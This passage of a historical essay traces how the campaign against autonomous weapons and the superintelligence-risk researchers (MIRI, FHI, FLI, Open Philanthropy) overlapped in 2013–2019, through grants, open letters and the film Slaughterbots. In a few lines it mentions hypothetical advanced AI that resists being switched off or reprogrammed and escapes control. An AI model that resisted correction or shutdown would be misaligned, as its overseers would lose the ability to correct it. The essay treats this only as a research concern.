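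Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on superintelligence. Any opponent of disarmament could make it, and it applies to landmines as much as to drones. Its weakness is that it compares a ban with a world in which the law-abiding powers need autonomous weapons to defend themselves. One member replied that they would not need them in the near future, because the American military had enough other advantages to win even if the major powers agreed not to build such weapons and a country like Iran built them anyway. Another thought cheating would be easy, because a government could build ordinary drones in large numbers and change their software at the last minute.

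The member who had made the point about Iran also thought it dangerous to have no ban, because if one major power built large numbers of fully autonomous drones, all the others would follow, and the arms race might eventually lead to unfriendly AI. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone suggested that a robot massacre might increase public support for research on friendly AI, much as Chernobyl had turned people against nuclear power. The same person feared that national instability could drive a group into reckless AGI research. These remarks connected autonomous weapons to LessWrong's usual concern, but only as something that might raise or lower the risk from superintelligence.

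None of this amounts to a MIRI policy. Forum comments are evidence of what their writers thought at the time. Yudkowsky's was a few sentences long and ended with a joke about the US military paying someone $10 million to get the same analysis half wrong. The post's claim about MIRI is better evidence, because its author had looked into the matter and nobody had an obvious motive to invent the claim.

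### Open Philanthropy's review of August 2015

Two years later, in August 2015, the funder Open Philanthropy addressed the same question of classification more carefully in its review of the risks from advanced AI. It called the review a shallow investigation, meaning a brief look to help it decide what to study further. Its staff had already named the subject a priority that March.

The review separated two kinds of danger. Under "loss of control of advanced agents", it set out Bostrom's argument at length, with several reasons for finding it plausible and several for doubting it. Under "peace, security, and privacy", it dealt much more briefly with people using AI as a weapon or for social control. Governments might use machine learning to analyse surveillance data, cyberattacks might become more dangerous, and a state might use a very capable system for strategy, research or influence.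 The review also briefly covered unemployment and the legal and moral status of AI systems, which the staff had not examined closely.

Most of the military material concerned management and strategy rather than autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy suggested that advanced AI might improve or even automate "the management and strategy of a country's military operations", and said the strategic consequences would differ from those of autonomous weapons. A nation that expected a rival to acquire such a system might fear for its nuclear deterrent, and that fear alone could be destabilising. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu and an adviser to the funder, suggested that this might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and now runs it.

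The campaign's standard does not cover Amodei's concern. Suppose that software plans a war, choosing which bases to attack and in what order, and an officer studies and approves every strike. Each strike might meet the requirement of meaningful human control, but a rival government could still find the new planning system alarming enough to attack first. A rule about individual attacks does not address a danger that comes from the speed or quality of the overall plan. The campaigners could fairly reply that they had never claimed to regulate military planning, and that their rule dealt with weapons that diplomats could already discuss.

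The staff understood that this class of risks had not been a major focus at MIRI or FHI, although it seemed potentially as important as loss of control. Both judgements were based on conversation with one adviser, Amodei, who also approved the paragraph containing them. The judgement about neglect has some independent support, since the author on LessWrong had reached the same conclusion about MIRI and Sandberg's history supports it for FHI. The judgement about importance concerned the future, and nobody could check it in 2015.

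Open Philanthropy's list of organisations working on AI risk included MIRI, FHI, FLI, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It left out ICRAC, Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. The omission makes sense for a list about advanced AI, but a donor persuaded by the passage on weaponisation would have found no arms-control group to support. The staff's questions for later did include whether funding models from international peace and security or nuclear policy could be adapted to AI.

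They also disagreed with the campaign's approach on practical grounds. The campaign wanted a treaty, while Open Philanthropy thought the risks and policy options for advanced AI were so poorly understood that advocating regulation would be premature. It listed unwarranted regulation among the possible harms of working in the field. The two positions were compatible, since a government could ban a well-defined weapon and leave AI research alone, but a funder anxious to avoid early regulation had little reason to seek out a coalition that mainly proposed new laws.

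### How far the research overlaps

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that much research on long-term problems might overlap with short-term ones, including surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment. Such research might therefore help with these nearer issues even if it never affected the distant outcome. The staff did not suggest that work on weapons would, in turn, teach anyone how to control advanced AI.

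Some of their own material suggested otherwise. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford who also advised the funder, worried about opaque automated systems like those involved in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices. He thought that as such systems grew more complex, people might lose the ability to "meaningfully understand or intervene" in them. If governments used them for executive functions, the result could be a loss of sovereignty. Moyes had a similar fear about commanders and weapons. Open Philanthropy classed Steinhardt's concern as loss of control, although it does not depend on a machine outwitting anyone.

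The following year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, revised the classification for Open Philanthropy. He distinguished misuse risks, in which people use a powerful technology for bad ends, from accident risks, in which a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. He was particularly interested in reducing future misuse, and suggested that nearer-term questions, such as limiting the misuse of drones and surveillance, could serve as "jumping-off points". On this view, work on armed drones could help prepare for advanced AI, a connection missing from the 2015 review.

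The change in priority was small. Karnofsky mentioned robotics in warfare and policing as potentially very important, then said that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. Because he was comparing causes by expected value, even a modest chance of so large a change outweighed the more certain harm from drones.

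### The grants of 2015

Funders can pay for work on a subject they consider secondary. In January 2015, after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals for technical research on future AI systems, but also for work on whether governments should ban some categories of autonomous weapons. It planned to spend about $6 million in the first round, and nearly 300 teams applied.

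Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's terms required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, so it could not use the whole budget if any winning project lasted only one or two. The extra grant also relieved this constraint. Open Philanthropy staff attended the panel meeting in late June that decided the awards, and Amodei had helped assess the first-round applications.

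The round supported 37 projects. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the total as about $7 million when it announced the awards in 2015, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the remaining $4 million of the programme would go to whichever areas looked most promising later.

The grant most clearly about weapons went to Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations then at the University of Denver. She received $136,918, about 2 per cent of the money, to study autonomous weapons and meaningful human control (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Heather Roff*). The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy with Bostrom as its lead investigator. Excluding the centre's award, the average was roughly $140,000 to $150,000, so the panel funded Roff's project at about the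 usual level. Weapons received a small share because few projects were about them.

Roff's partner was Article 36, which said in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* that the results would go into the discussions between states. Musk's money for keeping AI beneficial thus paid for work by one of the campaign's leading members on the campaign's central idea. This research grant led to the closest cooperation between the two sides in these years.

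Roff built a database of 284 weapons systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries. According to Kumar, she used public information to record whether each system had particular abilities, covering about 20 variables. She combined these into three indices. Self-mobility covered moving without help, self-direction covered identifying targets, and self-determination covered setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored highly on the first two, but few if any had the abilities in the third. Roff expected newer systems to need more of those abilities, because armies wanted weapons that could adapt and accept vaguer tasks.

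The third index also mattered to superintelligence researchers, because Bostrom's scenario requires a system that makes its own plans. By Roff's count, weapons deployed in 2016 were far from being able to do this. Her method is limited because public sources omit secret programmes, and recording an ability as present or absent does not show how well a weapon performs it. But the database gave both groups a way to see whether their subjects were converging.

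Roff herself did not expect machines to escape human control. She cited what the British Ministry of Defence called the Empty Hangar Problem, which is that nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an autonomous plane has decided to go to war. She thought that people would always choose to use these systems, and that a commander could not pass the moral duty of precaution to a machine. Her project summary called the link between AI and weapons "a pressing issue now", not a problem for the distant future.

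Another campaigner, ICRAC co-founder Peter Asaro, received $116,974 to study what the law should do when autonomous agents cause harm or break rules (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*). He told a reporter that most people feared AIs that would turn against humanity, but that the machines would be "largely indifferent to us", which meant they could still do great harm if people designed them badly (Stanford CIS, *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*). The remark is close to Bostrom's point about the paperclip factory, though Asaro may have had more ordinary AI in mind. Even so, at least one founder of the campaign was willing to discuss the dangers of badly designed AI in terms that MIRI's supporters would have recognised.

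### One phrase in two research programmes

In a 2016 paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes listed requirements for meaningful human control. These included predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and an opportunity for people to intervene in time. Open Philanthropy's staff had found similar technical directions most promising in the grant round, such as transparency, robustness when circumstances change, and systems that can judge their own uncertainty. A commander would want all of these from a weapon. The claim that the research overlapped was therefore correct for the technical half of the campaign's problem.

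AI safety research and the campaign differed on whether a human must make each decision. Another 2015 grant summary, on the Future of Life Institute grants page, also used the phrase "meaningful human control", for an arrangement in which every decision reflects what a human operator wants. The researcher thought such control would become limiting and expensive as AI grew more capable, and planned to study systems that act as the operator would have acted if asked. An AI safety researcher could count such a system as a success if its predictions were accurate. The campaign would reject it for weapons because, even if the machine correctly predicted that an officer would have fired, the officer would not have made the decision.

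Another grant went to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, for workshops to bring together people studying different parts of the control of intelligent machines. The applicants listed autonomous weapons alongside driverless cars and service robots, and said that researchers on one part were often unaware of related work elsewhere. The LessWrong author's experience supports this claim. So does the summer newsletter in which the Future of Life Institute (2015) announced both its research grants and its open letter on autonomous weapons, because the institute was unusual in having both to announce.

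### Was the divide about time?

Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called those focused on near-term AI "presentists" and those focused on long-term AI "futurists". He thought the two groups could support each other, since technical research and policy could make both near-term and long-term AI more beneficial. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI*, argued that the split was a mistake and that the connections between the two sets of concerns deserved more attention. The 2015 grants fit these hopes fairly well, since one round funded both Roff's work on existing weapons and MIRI's work on superintelligent systems, and the panel did not need to decide which mattered more.

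Timing explains less well why people classed the weapons as they did. The 2013 post had "near-term" in its title, but its critics on LessWrong objected that drones were not clever enough to count as AI risk, regardless of when they arrived. Not everyone expected the weapons to arrive first, either. One participant in that discussion predicted that the US Air Force would remove humans from decisions on individual flights around 2045, and from running whole squadrons around 2065. Karnofsky's 20-year window for transformative AI ended in 2036. Simple autonomous weapons already existed, but on these guesses the drone armies that worried the post's author were as distant as the supposedly long-term problem.

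Amodei's example, an AI able to run a country's military strategy, is even harder to fit. Such an AI would be very advanced, and the consequences might be catastrophic, so an interest in the long term should have led MIRI and FHI to study it. Open Philanthropy nevertheless found that they had not made it a major focus. Its review distinguished harm that people do with AI from harm that an AI does against its makers' intentions. It placed autonomous weapons in the first category, with surveillance and cyberattacks. FHI did not entirely ignore that category. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quoted a rationale for Bostrom's new centre that named irresponsible governments as a danger alongside the technology itself.

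Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) came closer in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They argued that the near-term/long-term distinction mixed up four questions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. The first question explains the quarrel over the term "AI risk", and the last explains Karnofsky's ranking. But none of the four separates a tyrant with obedient drones from a machine that disobeys everyone, a distinction the LessWrong author kept having to defend. They also leave out the reason given by the post's most persistent critic, who thought the danger was real but expected to have no influence over it.

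## The two open letters of 2015

In 2015 FLI circulated two open letters on AI. The January letter called for research to keep AI beneficial, and the July letter called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, helped to produce both. In 2013 the most persistent critic on LessWrong had doubted that anyone on the forum could influence military policy. By 2015 FLI had supporters who perhaps could, including the heads of AI laboratories and several past presidents of the field's professional societies, and many of these supporters signed both letters.

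### The January letter and its research agenda

The Future of Life Institute's January letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed the institute's conference in Puerto Rico. The letter was short and mild. It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned neither weapons nor superintelligence.

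The agenda attached to the letter covered both subjects. In the published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided the work into short-term and long-term research. They put autonomous weapons in the short-term half, in a section on law and ethics that also covered driverless cars and privacy. They asked whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban it, and whether governments could enforce the ban. They also asked whether such weapons might start wars by accident or become the favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. They took no position on a ban, but they cited work from the campaign's side, including *Losing Humanity* and papers by Roff and Asaro.

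The three authors discussed superintelligence cautiously, at the very end of the long-term half. They quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on it. To justify spending money on such an uncertain prospect, they compared the research to home insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably not burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

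This reasoning supports a modest research budget but not a treaty. A government wants more than a non-negligible chance of danger before it gives up a weapon, so Russell and others needed a stronger argument when they asked for a ban six months later.

The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in both halves of the agenda. In the short-term half, Russell and colleagues wrote that people might want to keep such control over vehicles and weapons, either by approving each action or by supervising the machine and stepping in when necessary. In the long-term half, they used the phrase for very capable systems that might resist being switched off or reprogrammed, and proposed research on "corrigible" systems that would not resist. A supervisor who can step in has enough control over a weapon that doesn't resist, but could fail to control a system that does. Russell and colleagues put both problems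 under one heading and did not discuss this difference.

Roff, an ICRAC member, had spoken on autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico at FLI's invitation. In *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the agenda's inclusion of autonomous weapons and quoted its passages on weapons and short-term control. The campaign described FLI as an organisation working to reduce existential risks, but did not mention superintelligence or the agenda's long-term half.

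### The argument of the July letter

In April 2015 Russell addressed the second CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Communications of the ACM, he told delegates that the prospect of such weapons was starting to damage the reputation of AI research and that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the subject. GBH (2015) reported that the open letter was his idea. He and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, presented it on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. FLI helped to organise the letter and verified the signatures. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he hoped it would "help move the UN talks along".

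The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is only four paragraphs long. It begins by defining autonomous weapons, much as the campaign did, as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This would cover an armed quadcopter that hunts for people meeting preset criteria, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, whose targets humans choose. The signatories said that armies could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades", in practice if not legally. They repeated a description of these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

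They then acknowledged the usual arguments on both sides, that robots might save the lives of an army's own soldiers and might for the same reason make it easier to go to war. But the key question, in their view, was whether to start a global AI arms race. If any major military power pushed ahead, they thought a race would be "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no expensive or hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply.

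The signatories expected the weapons to spread from the arsenals to the black market, and then to terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their people, and warlords planning ethnic cleansing. They thought the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group. They also argued that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, did not want to build weapons, and feared that colleagues who did would provoke a public backlash and deprive society of the benefits of AI. They ended by asking for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

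It is plausible that if one military power builds autonomous weapons, all of them will, since a government that sees a rival build a useful weapon will usually want one too. A participant in the LessWrong discussion had made the same prediction in 2013. The signatories did not defend it, and their own example of chemical weapons complicates it. States banned chemical weapons even though several armies had used poison gas in the First World War. An arms race can therefore end after it has started, although governments may find a cheap and accurate weapon harder to give up than gas.

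A weapon that is cheap and needs no rare materials is also hard to keep from people who ignore a ban. Banning armies from having such weapons would cut off most of the supply if terrorists bought or stole them from large military orders, but it would do much less if terrorists could assemble them from civilian drones and ordinary software. The letter describes the first route. Walsh defended it in an article for The Conversation (2015), arguing that under a ban, anyone who wanted the weapons would have to develop the technology themselves because they could not buy it.

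Walsh added that conventional forces could still use any defensive technology they liked. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that a ban would leave only rogue nations with drone armies, since law-abiding countries could keep machines for shooting the drones down. But the word "offensive", which the signatories did not define, made the letter's demand narrower than the comprehensive ban the campaign had sought since 2013. The Korean sentry gun guards a border, so its owners could call it defensive, and a treaty that followed the letter's wording might have left it legal. Russell himself mentioned these guns in a radio interview on the day of the launch to show that some of the technology already existed, and called the idea of robots tracking and killing people "repulsive".

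### What the signatories left out

In every danger the signatories of the July letter described, a person uses the weapon on purpose. They did not mention AGI or existential risk, or appeal to superintelligence or loss of control of advanced AI, and their argument did not depend on a machine having goals of its own. In the letter's last sentence, "meaningful human control" has the campaign's meaning and applies to weapons.

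A person could therefore sign the letter whatever they thought about superintelligence, even if they dismissed the idea. The signatures are good evidence that many AI researchers opposed offensive autonomous weapons, but not that they shared the concerns of MIRI or FHI. The omission also doesn't show that the organisers saw no connection between the two subjects. Russell and Tegmark had covered both in the January agenda, and that summer Russell discussed AI risk on a Washington panel with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, according to the Future of Life Institute. Keeping the letter to one subject made it easier to sign and gave diplomats less reason to dismiss it as science fiction, though it is a guess that the organisers limited it for these reasons.

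The signatories also left out most of the campaign's case, including whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, who answers for a wrongful death, and whether killing by machine violates human dignity. Their worry about dictators is closer to the 2013 LessWrong post, whose author feared soldiers who would never refuse an order. They gave AI researchers their own reason to want a ban, which added to the campaign's legal and moral arguments. More accurate weapons would weaken the early legal objection but increase the danger from assassins and ethnic cleansers.

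### Who signed

The July letter kept gaining signatures, so published totals differ. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), a post dated 29 July, reported signatures from over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. An undated copy distributed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. That copy is probably from 2015, because the campaign's count of researchers had reached 3,037 by 15 January 2016. A later version of FLI's page gives a total of 34,378. The page is dated 9 February 2016, but its counter kept running after that, so the total is not from that date.

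Researchers made up about 15 per cent of the signatories in the campaign's copy of the letter. The large totals therefore mostly measure public support, and the number of researchers who signed is the better measure of opinion in the field. Even that number is weak evidence of how common the view was, because researchers who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

The January letter started much smaller. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 signatories. A week later the letter had more than 4,000, and FLI's page eventually showed 11,251.

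Many of the leading researchers on superintelligence signed the January letter. Signatories from FHI included Bostrom, Sandberg, Daniel Dewey, Stuart Armstrong and Toby Ord. Those from MIRI included Yudkowsky, Soares, Katja Grace, Benja Fallenstein and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director. Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley who later became prominent in alignment research, also signed.

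For the July letter, the published selections of signatories confirm fewer names from that side. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, an early copy of the letter with some of its signatories, lists Tallinn, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, all founders of FLI. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) adds Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who founded that centre with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. These lists name only a few dozen of the many thousands of signatories, so the absence of Bostrom or Yudkowsky is no evidence that either man refused to sign.

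The overlap is clearer among mainstream AI researchers and celebrities. Russell, Walsh, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both letters. The July signatories also included two people from the campaign's side who knew the subject well, Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, and Roff.

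### The reception

Campaigners were pleased with the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) said it was swelling the ranks of a growing movement. It pointed out that Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had signed along with 21 of his engineers and scientists, and that CCW states would decide in November whether to continue their talks. The names were useful to the coalition because opponents had accused it of hype. Critics such as Arkin could still call its position pathos, but they would have had more trouble claiming that Hassabis did not understand AI.

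Asaro welcomed the letter for the same reason in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay he wrote for Scientific American a week after the launch. He compared the letter with the 1955 appeal in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others warned about nuclear war, and said that in both cases the people who knew most about a technology had spoken against its use in weapons. The 1955 appeal led to the Pugwash conferences, which by 2015 had a seat on the campaign's steering committee.

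Asaro then restored the legal and moral arguments that the signatories had omitted. He also named two risks besides an arms race. Enemies might hack the weapons, and autonomous weapons fighting one another might start or escalate a war without any human deciding to. In the second case, people would lose control of a war, a larger loss than a commander losing control of one weapon. This still differs from Bostrom's scenario, because the machines might be quite simple and would not need to resist being switched off.

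One critic still read superintelligence into the letter. *Tech and Science leaders confront strong AI with bold PR* (Siegel, 2015), published on the robotics news site Robohub, carried a complaint that the letter overstated how close "strong AI" was, in "the quasi-religious tone of Singularitarianism". Strong AI here means roughly the same as AGI, and Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence soon. The critic also objected that the letter undersold autonomous weapons already in use, and suggested that at worst it was publicity for its signatories' commercial AI products.

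The complaint about strong AI is based on a misreading of the letter. "Within years, not decades" referred to weapons such as the armed quadcopter, which doesn't need anything like human intelligence. The complaint about existing weapons is fairer, because the letter omitted the sentry guns in Korea and missile defences that fire by themselves, although Russell mentioned the guns in his interview. As for the complaint about publicity, the signatories admitted their interest in protecting AI's reputation, and several of them ran or worked for companies that sold AI. That interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

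The mistake about strong AI is understandable, because FLI had released the January letter only six months earlier, and Musk and Hawking, the most famous signatories of both letters, had each warned publicly in 2014 that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Euronews' *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) introduced the July letter as a warning about "the danger of Artificial Intelligence" before explaining that it was about weapons. The celebrities who drew attention to the campaign also revived the association with strong AI that it had spent two years trying to escape.

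Other critics disputed the case for a ban. According to Gizmodo, the technology writer Evan Ackerman argued that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving, so engineers should make them ethical. He added that they might cause fewer casualties than human soldiers. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, agreed in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that the weapons needed arms control but preferred regulation to a ban. Jai Galliott, another philosopher, called the letter "misguided" and "reckless", and argued that no robot really kills without human intervention. Walsh replied to him at length in The Conversation.

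The most detailed criticism came three years later. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, shared the signatories' unease but thought their science was weak. They noted that the letter's definition shortens one from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The full version says "once activated" and includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. They also cited the directive to show that an autonomous weapon need not be lethal. They found the letter's notion of an autonomous weapon obscure because "autonomous" has several senses, one of which would cover guided missiles that have existed for years. They accepted that the letter described something newer, a weapon whose target people specify in advance by a rule instead of aiming the weapon themselves.

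Ganascia and colleagues also doubted that the weapons were only years away. Existing systems recognised large objects such as tanks and radars by comparing sensor readings with stored signatures, and could not tell whether civilians were standing nearby. They wrote that a machine can easily check whether a target is moving, but that it is hard for it to pick out a person who resembles a sketch and is trying to hide. They thought a system would also need to check its planned attacks against humanitarian law, which might delay the weapons indefinitely.

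The criticism of the definition is weak, since the signatories gave the armed quadcopter as an example and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The doubt about feasibility is more serious, but it applies mainly to armies that intend to obey the law. A warlord who wants to kill everyone in a valley does not need software that judges proportionality, and the signatories had claimed only that the weapons were feasible in practice. Later events have partly supported them, although the few strikes by independently operating drones that activists described in 2026 fall far short of making autonomous weapons as common as the Kalashnikov.

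### Joined agendas or borrowed names

The January agenda came closer to connecting superintelligence risk and autonomous weapons than the July letter did. Russell and colleagues discussed both subjects, cited writers from both groups and looked for technical work that might help with both. Even so, a reader could use the material on one subject and ignore the other, as the campaign did.

The July letter helped the campaign against autonomous weapons far more than it helped research on superintelligence. FLI gave the campaign a list of distinguished names, a website and an argument about arms races, and the signatories adopted the campaign's standard of human control. The phrase "AI arms race" could also have covered the risk that laboratories or governments in a hurry to build more capable AI might neglect safety, but the signatories applied it only to weapons. Some advocates later argued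 that a weapons treaty would prepare governments for treaties on AGI, but that argument does not appear in the letter.

It is a little too harsh to say that the researchers who signed the weapons letter only lent their names. Thousands of them were giving an opinion about technology they understood, and Russell had already made the same case to diplomats in Geneva. The letter made AI researchers part of the weapons campaign, but it did not bring the campaigners into the work on superintelligence, which nobody had asked them to join.

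Walsh organised another letter in August 2017, after the UN postponed talks on the weapons. His university's press release reported 116 signatories from 26 countries, all founders of robotics or AI companies. One of them, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, contrasted autonomous weapons with other possible forms of AI that "still remain in the realm of science fiction". The press release announced a call for a ban, but in the letter the founders asked states only to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", and The Cipher Brief warned that many news reports had overstated their request. In July 2018 FLI published a pledge that required more of its signatories, who promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Their commitment did not depend on the diplomats in Geneva agreeing on a treaty.

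## The film Slaughterbots and the dispute over its scenario

By 2017 Stuart Russell had argued against autonomous weapons before diplomats, in articles and in the open letter of July 2015, but the governments he most wanted to persuade had not changed their positions. He decided to show people what he feared in a film. *Slaughterbots*, which runs about eight minutes, appeared on 12 November 2017, and diplomats in Geneva saw it the same week. Within weeks an expert on military autonomy wrote a long rebuttal. The argument that followed was more about facts than morals: whether anyone would build such weapons, what they would cost and whether people could defend themselves.

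### The film and its reception

Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he thought the Terminator pictures in the press suggested that the danger was a computer that becomes conscious and hates people. FLI paid for a film to replace that image. Matt Wood wrote it and Stewart Sugg directed it for Space Digital, a British production company. Crowder (2017), who interviewed Russell for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called him the film's prime mover. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots released the film in partnership with FLI, according to The Irish News' *Scientists warn of dangers of ‘killer' AI drones in dystopian film* (2017).

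The film begins at a product launch, where the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive. He demonstrates it on a mannequin, then says that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. In the news reports that follow, attackers who are never identified use the drones to kill members of the US Congress, and then student activists in several countries.

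Russell speaks for the last forty seconds. He says that the film shows what happens when people combine and shrink existing technologies. He adds that AI could do humanity enormous good, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

The first showing coincided with the first meeting of the CCW's group of government experts, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) dates to 13–17 November. Russell recalled that the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates, who opposed the weapons, had earlier given a similar estimate, saying that armies could develop them within 20 to 30 years. Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops".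 After the film came out, many of his colleagues in AI thought the executive's presentation in the film was real.

By late December the film had more than two million views, and stills from it gradually took the place of the Terminator in press reports. Critics thought one piece of science fiction had merely replaced another. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* called it "sensationalist" and complained that the film-makers had even built a website for the imaginary company. Fortson, a journalist who interviewed Russell, found it slightly ironic that the man behind *Slaughterbots* refuses interviews unless the newspaper promises not to print a picture of the Terminator. But Russell objected to the Terminator because it misidentified the danger, and a frightening film about the right danger is consistent with that objection.

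### Why the drones need no will of their own

The drones in the film work as intended, finding and killing the people their senders chose. Russell compared this kind of autonomy to a chess program's. People write and start the program, but they do not choose its moves, because they cannot know in advance what positions will come up. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera detects after launch, with "no evil intent, no self-awareness".

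The drones are so dangerous because nobody has to supervise them. An army that wants to fly ten thousand remotely piloted drones at once needs ten thousand pilots, but a few people can launch as many autonomous drones as they can buy. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) had already identified this scalability, rather than any superiority over human soldiers, as the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons. Russell thought the end point was a cheap weapon of mass destruction that can select its victims and scale from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. A swarm might kill every male in a city between certain ages, or every member of a religious group, without destroying the buildings.

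Others outside FLI accepted the classification. HSToday's *Should Killer Drone Swarms Be Considered Weapons of Mass Destruction?* reported on an article that Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare analyst, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute. Kallenborn opened with the film and argued that governments should treat armed, fully autonomous swarms like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

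The film's scenario does not require superintelligence or even a failure of alignment, since the drones do exactly what their users intend. Humans control the drones throughout, although the police cannot find out who they are. The 2013 LessWrong post warned of a tyrant with similarly obedient machines, whereas in the film anyone with money can get them.

The film also departed from the campaign's early legal case, even though the campaign helped release it. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch had written to Russell for support, raising the possibility that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. He came to think that this focus on accidental targeting was "a strategic mistake". Like Rosert and Sauer, he saw the weakness of relying on distinction, and he added that doing so drew attention away from what would happen if the software worked.

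His own argument was not clearly the better strategy. In his 2015 talk to the CCW, he had appealed to national self-interest instead of morality. He recalled that the talk made him extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British, whose self-interest he had been addressing. He took hope from the precedent of biological weapons. American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969. But generals have found drones far more useful on the battlefield than they ever found biological weapons.

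The mass-destruction argument also supports a narrower treaty than the campaign wanted. In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited advocates and opponents of the weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only small weapons designed to kill people. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, was a precedent. Such a ban would rule out the swarm but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing but disliked it because states would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. The Korean sentry gun that Moyes wanted to forbid would probably have been large enough to stay legal.

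### Russell's two problems

Russell is the best example of one person who held both sets of worries. He campaigned against autonomous weapons for years and also wrote one of the best-known books on losing control of advanced AI, though he mostly kept the two concerns separate.

In May 2015, Stuart Russell wrote a comment for *Nature* that dealt only with weapons and did not argue that they might escape their owners. He predicted that physics, such as how far and how fast a small machine can fly, would limit the weapons more than any defect in their AI. He still expected armies to deploy them in the millions and leave people "utterly defenceless". He noted that nearly all CCW states agreed on the need for meaningful human control, but that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant.

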